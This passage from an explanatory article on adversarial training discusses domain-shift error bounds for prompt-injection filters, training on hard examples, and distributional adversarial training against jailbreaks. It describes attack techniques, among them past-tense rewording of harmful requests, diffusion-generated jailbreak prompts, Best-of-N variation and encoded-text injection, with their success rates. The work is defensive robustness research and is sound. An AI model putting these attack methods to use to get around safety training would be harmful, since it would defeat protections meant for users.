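To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest total error. On the new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The middle term limits how much more often they can disagree on the new data than on the training data. On the training data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors gives the bound.

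Suppose a developer builds an input filter from attack prompts, and it misclassifies 5% of new prompts of the same kind. Suppose also that two possible filters disagree on 10% of attack prompts but 40% of users' prompts, and that no other pair has a larger gap. If the best possible filter's error rates on attack prompts and users' prompts add up to 2%, the developer can be sure only that the new filter misclassifies at most 5% + 30% + 2%, or 37%, of users' prompts. Collecting more attacks of the same kind can reduce only the 5% term.

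The injection filter that learned to reject encoded text is an example of the middle term. If every encoded prompt in the training data is malicious, this filter gives the same answers on that data as one that flags only malicious encoded text, but the two filters disagree on every harmless encoded request.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the bigger worry for fluent questions. It is large because every filter that reads only the text does badly either on the reworded algebra problem or on the harmless questions it resembles. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when $\lambda$ is large, training on the source data can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

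The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, so the filter in the example might still be wrong on only 5% of users' prompts. The theorem covers classifiers that choose between two labels, but a fine-tuned language model writes text, so for fine-tuning the bound only suggests what could go wrong.

A developer can check how closely attack prompts resemble users' prompts by training a simple classifier to tell them apart, which doesn't require correct answers to any of the prompts. If the classifier separates them easily, good results on the attacks are weak evidence of how the model will perform for users.

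The theory also supports mixing in ordinary data. If training gives a weight of $\alpha$ to errors on users' prompts and $1-\alpha$ to errors on attacks, the weighted error differs from the error on users' prompts by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda\right).$$

With equal weights, the 32 points of possible extra error in the example become 16.

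*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) reports similar losses in two Qwen3 models fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. The researchers trained them on 5,000 pairs of examples with and without hallucinations. The models got better at finding hallucinations in new examples from the same collection and in Chinese text from elsewhere, but worse on English text and on tasks involving AI agents. The researchers attribute the losses to different kinds of error and more complicated contexts.

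### Tests on newer models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are small by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters each, and newer models might learn more from their failures. The strongest evidence that they do is *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), which split school maths problems into those a model solved less than 25% of the time and the rest. It then trained the model on either the hard problems or an equal number of the others.

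| Accuracy on new maths problems | Trained on failures | Trained on an equal number of others | Trained on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 68% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 71% | 85% |

Nobody wrote these problems to fool a model, so the experiment tests how useful failures are as training data when no attacker is involved. The training method probably explains much of the contrast with the 2021 trial. The model answers each problem several times, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the group's average reward, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

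If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and gives $G$ independent answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The useful failures are on problems that the model sometimes gets right, because these are more likely to produce a group with both right and wrong answers. With eight answers per group, the chance of such a mix is 90% for a problem the model solves 25% of the time, 15% for one it solves 98% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time.

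This method also avoids some of the problems with using failures as training data. A model rarely produces by chance a wrong answer that the answer key lists as correct, or a fact it has never learned, so training on those questions mostly has no effect rather than a harmful one. A rewording that makes a model fail half the time would be a good training prompt.

The evidence that these gains extend to different problems is very weak. Pikus and colleagues report that a model trained on the hardest tenth of the problems did better on a harder competition, but that test had only 15 questions. Given eight attempts at each question, the model solved six (40%), compared with five (33.3%) before training.

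Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less favourable conclusion with seven Qwen and Llama models. They used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, divided each dataset into ten levels, and trained on one level at a time. The models improved most on levels close to the one they were trained on. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew, and some models did worse than before training. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers, as in the 2021 trial, so their results don't directly contradict those of the other newer study.

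*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image-reading models, comes closest to the comparison needed for hallucination, between training on adversarial examples and training on ordinary ones. The researchers had one model edit pictures to mislead another. For example, the first model might add a canister near a phone so that the second misjudges where the phone is. They trained the two models in turn for three rounds, and also trained a control model on pictures without adversarial edits.

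| Test | Before training | Ordinary pictures | Adversarial pictures | Share of the gain that ordinary pictures also gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 77.1 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 91% |
| HallusionBench (illusions and hallucinations) | 67.5 | 67.9 | 69.2 | 25% |
| VStar (fine detail and position) | 71.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 41% |
| HRBench-4K (high-resolution pictures) | 64.1 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 92% |

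Training on adversarial pictures raised the POPE score by 2.9 points, but training on ordinary pictures raised it by 2.6, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the benefit of using adversarial ones. A larger share of the gain on HallusionBench depended on the pictures being adversarial, though that gain was only 1.7 points. The adversarial pictures had their clearest advantage on VStar, but the team had made the training pictures from VStar images. That advantage still seems real, since the same adversarial pictures also beat ordinary ones on VStar by 2 to 5 points for four other models.

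When Bao and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest pictures, it scored 73.1 on VStar, lower than with ordinary pictures. They normally kept a picture only if the model got it right between three and seven times out of ten. The lower score fits their training method, which also learns from differences between answers to the same question and so needs a mix of right and wrong answers.

### Generating varied attacks with a diffusion model

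If a fix carries over poorly because the attacks are too similar, a developer could try to generate more varied ones. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) do this for harmful requests in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They note that a model can learn to refuse an elaborate attack and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense.

Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of only writing from left to right. The researchers therefore fixed the start of a harmful reply and had the model fill in prompts that could have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect.

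They combined these prompts with an existing technique that alters the numbers representing a prompt inside the model. For a prompt $x$ and harmful reply $y$, the software looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the following quantity largest, and training then makes it smaller:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \log p(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta).$$

The model thus learns to prefer the refusal even after the worst change the software can find. Training also penalizes the model for changing its answers to ordinary conversations.

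The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 100 harmful requests from a different collection. The last column gives the result on XSTest, which measures whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model and training | At least one of five attacks succeeds | Diffusion attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no extra training | 100% | 98% | 66% |
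| Llama3-8B, internal changes only | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B, diffusion prompts only | 88% | 23% | 54% |
| Llama3-8B, both | 36% | 32% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 100% | 99% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, internal changes only | 93% | 92% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, both | 18% | 14% | 46% |

The fall from 88% to 36% for Llama comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, which generates prompts the same way as the training data. Against each of the other four attacks, the older technique had already cut the success rate to 13% or less. Training on diffusion prompts alone carried over to some other attacks. Plain harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time instead of 33%, but Best-of-N, which tries many random variations, still succeeded 88% of the time.

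Two further experiments on Llama tested the number of prompts and their quality separately. When the researchers raised the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the model resisted 78% of diffusion attacks instead of 46%. When they trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, it resisted 39%, less than with a single effective prompt, at the same level of helpfulness as with the 16 most effective. So for harmful requests, prompts that work as attacks do make better training data than similar prompts that don't.

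Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from the average on natural ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the generated and natural distributions of prompts. As with the older bound, the guarantee is useful only if the training prompts resemble those the model will receive.

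The method would need substantial changes to work on hallucination. A harmful reply is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so the researchers can start from the reply and train the model to refuse every prompt that leads to it. But "Chicago" is a false answer to a question about Barack Obama's birthplace and a correct answer to many others, so a diffusion model that starts from that word would mostly produce questions it answers correctly. Starting from a complete false sentence would help, but someone would still have to check each generated question and supply the right answer. Refusal would often be the wrong target, and even when the goal was to block harmful requests, the combined training reduced the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 66% to 46%.
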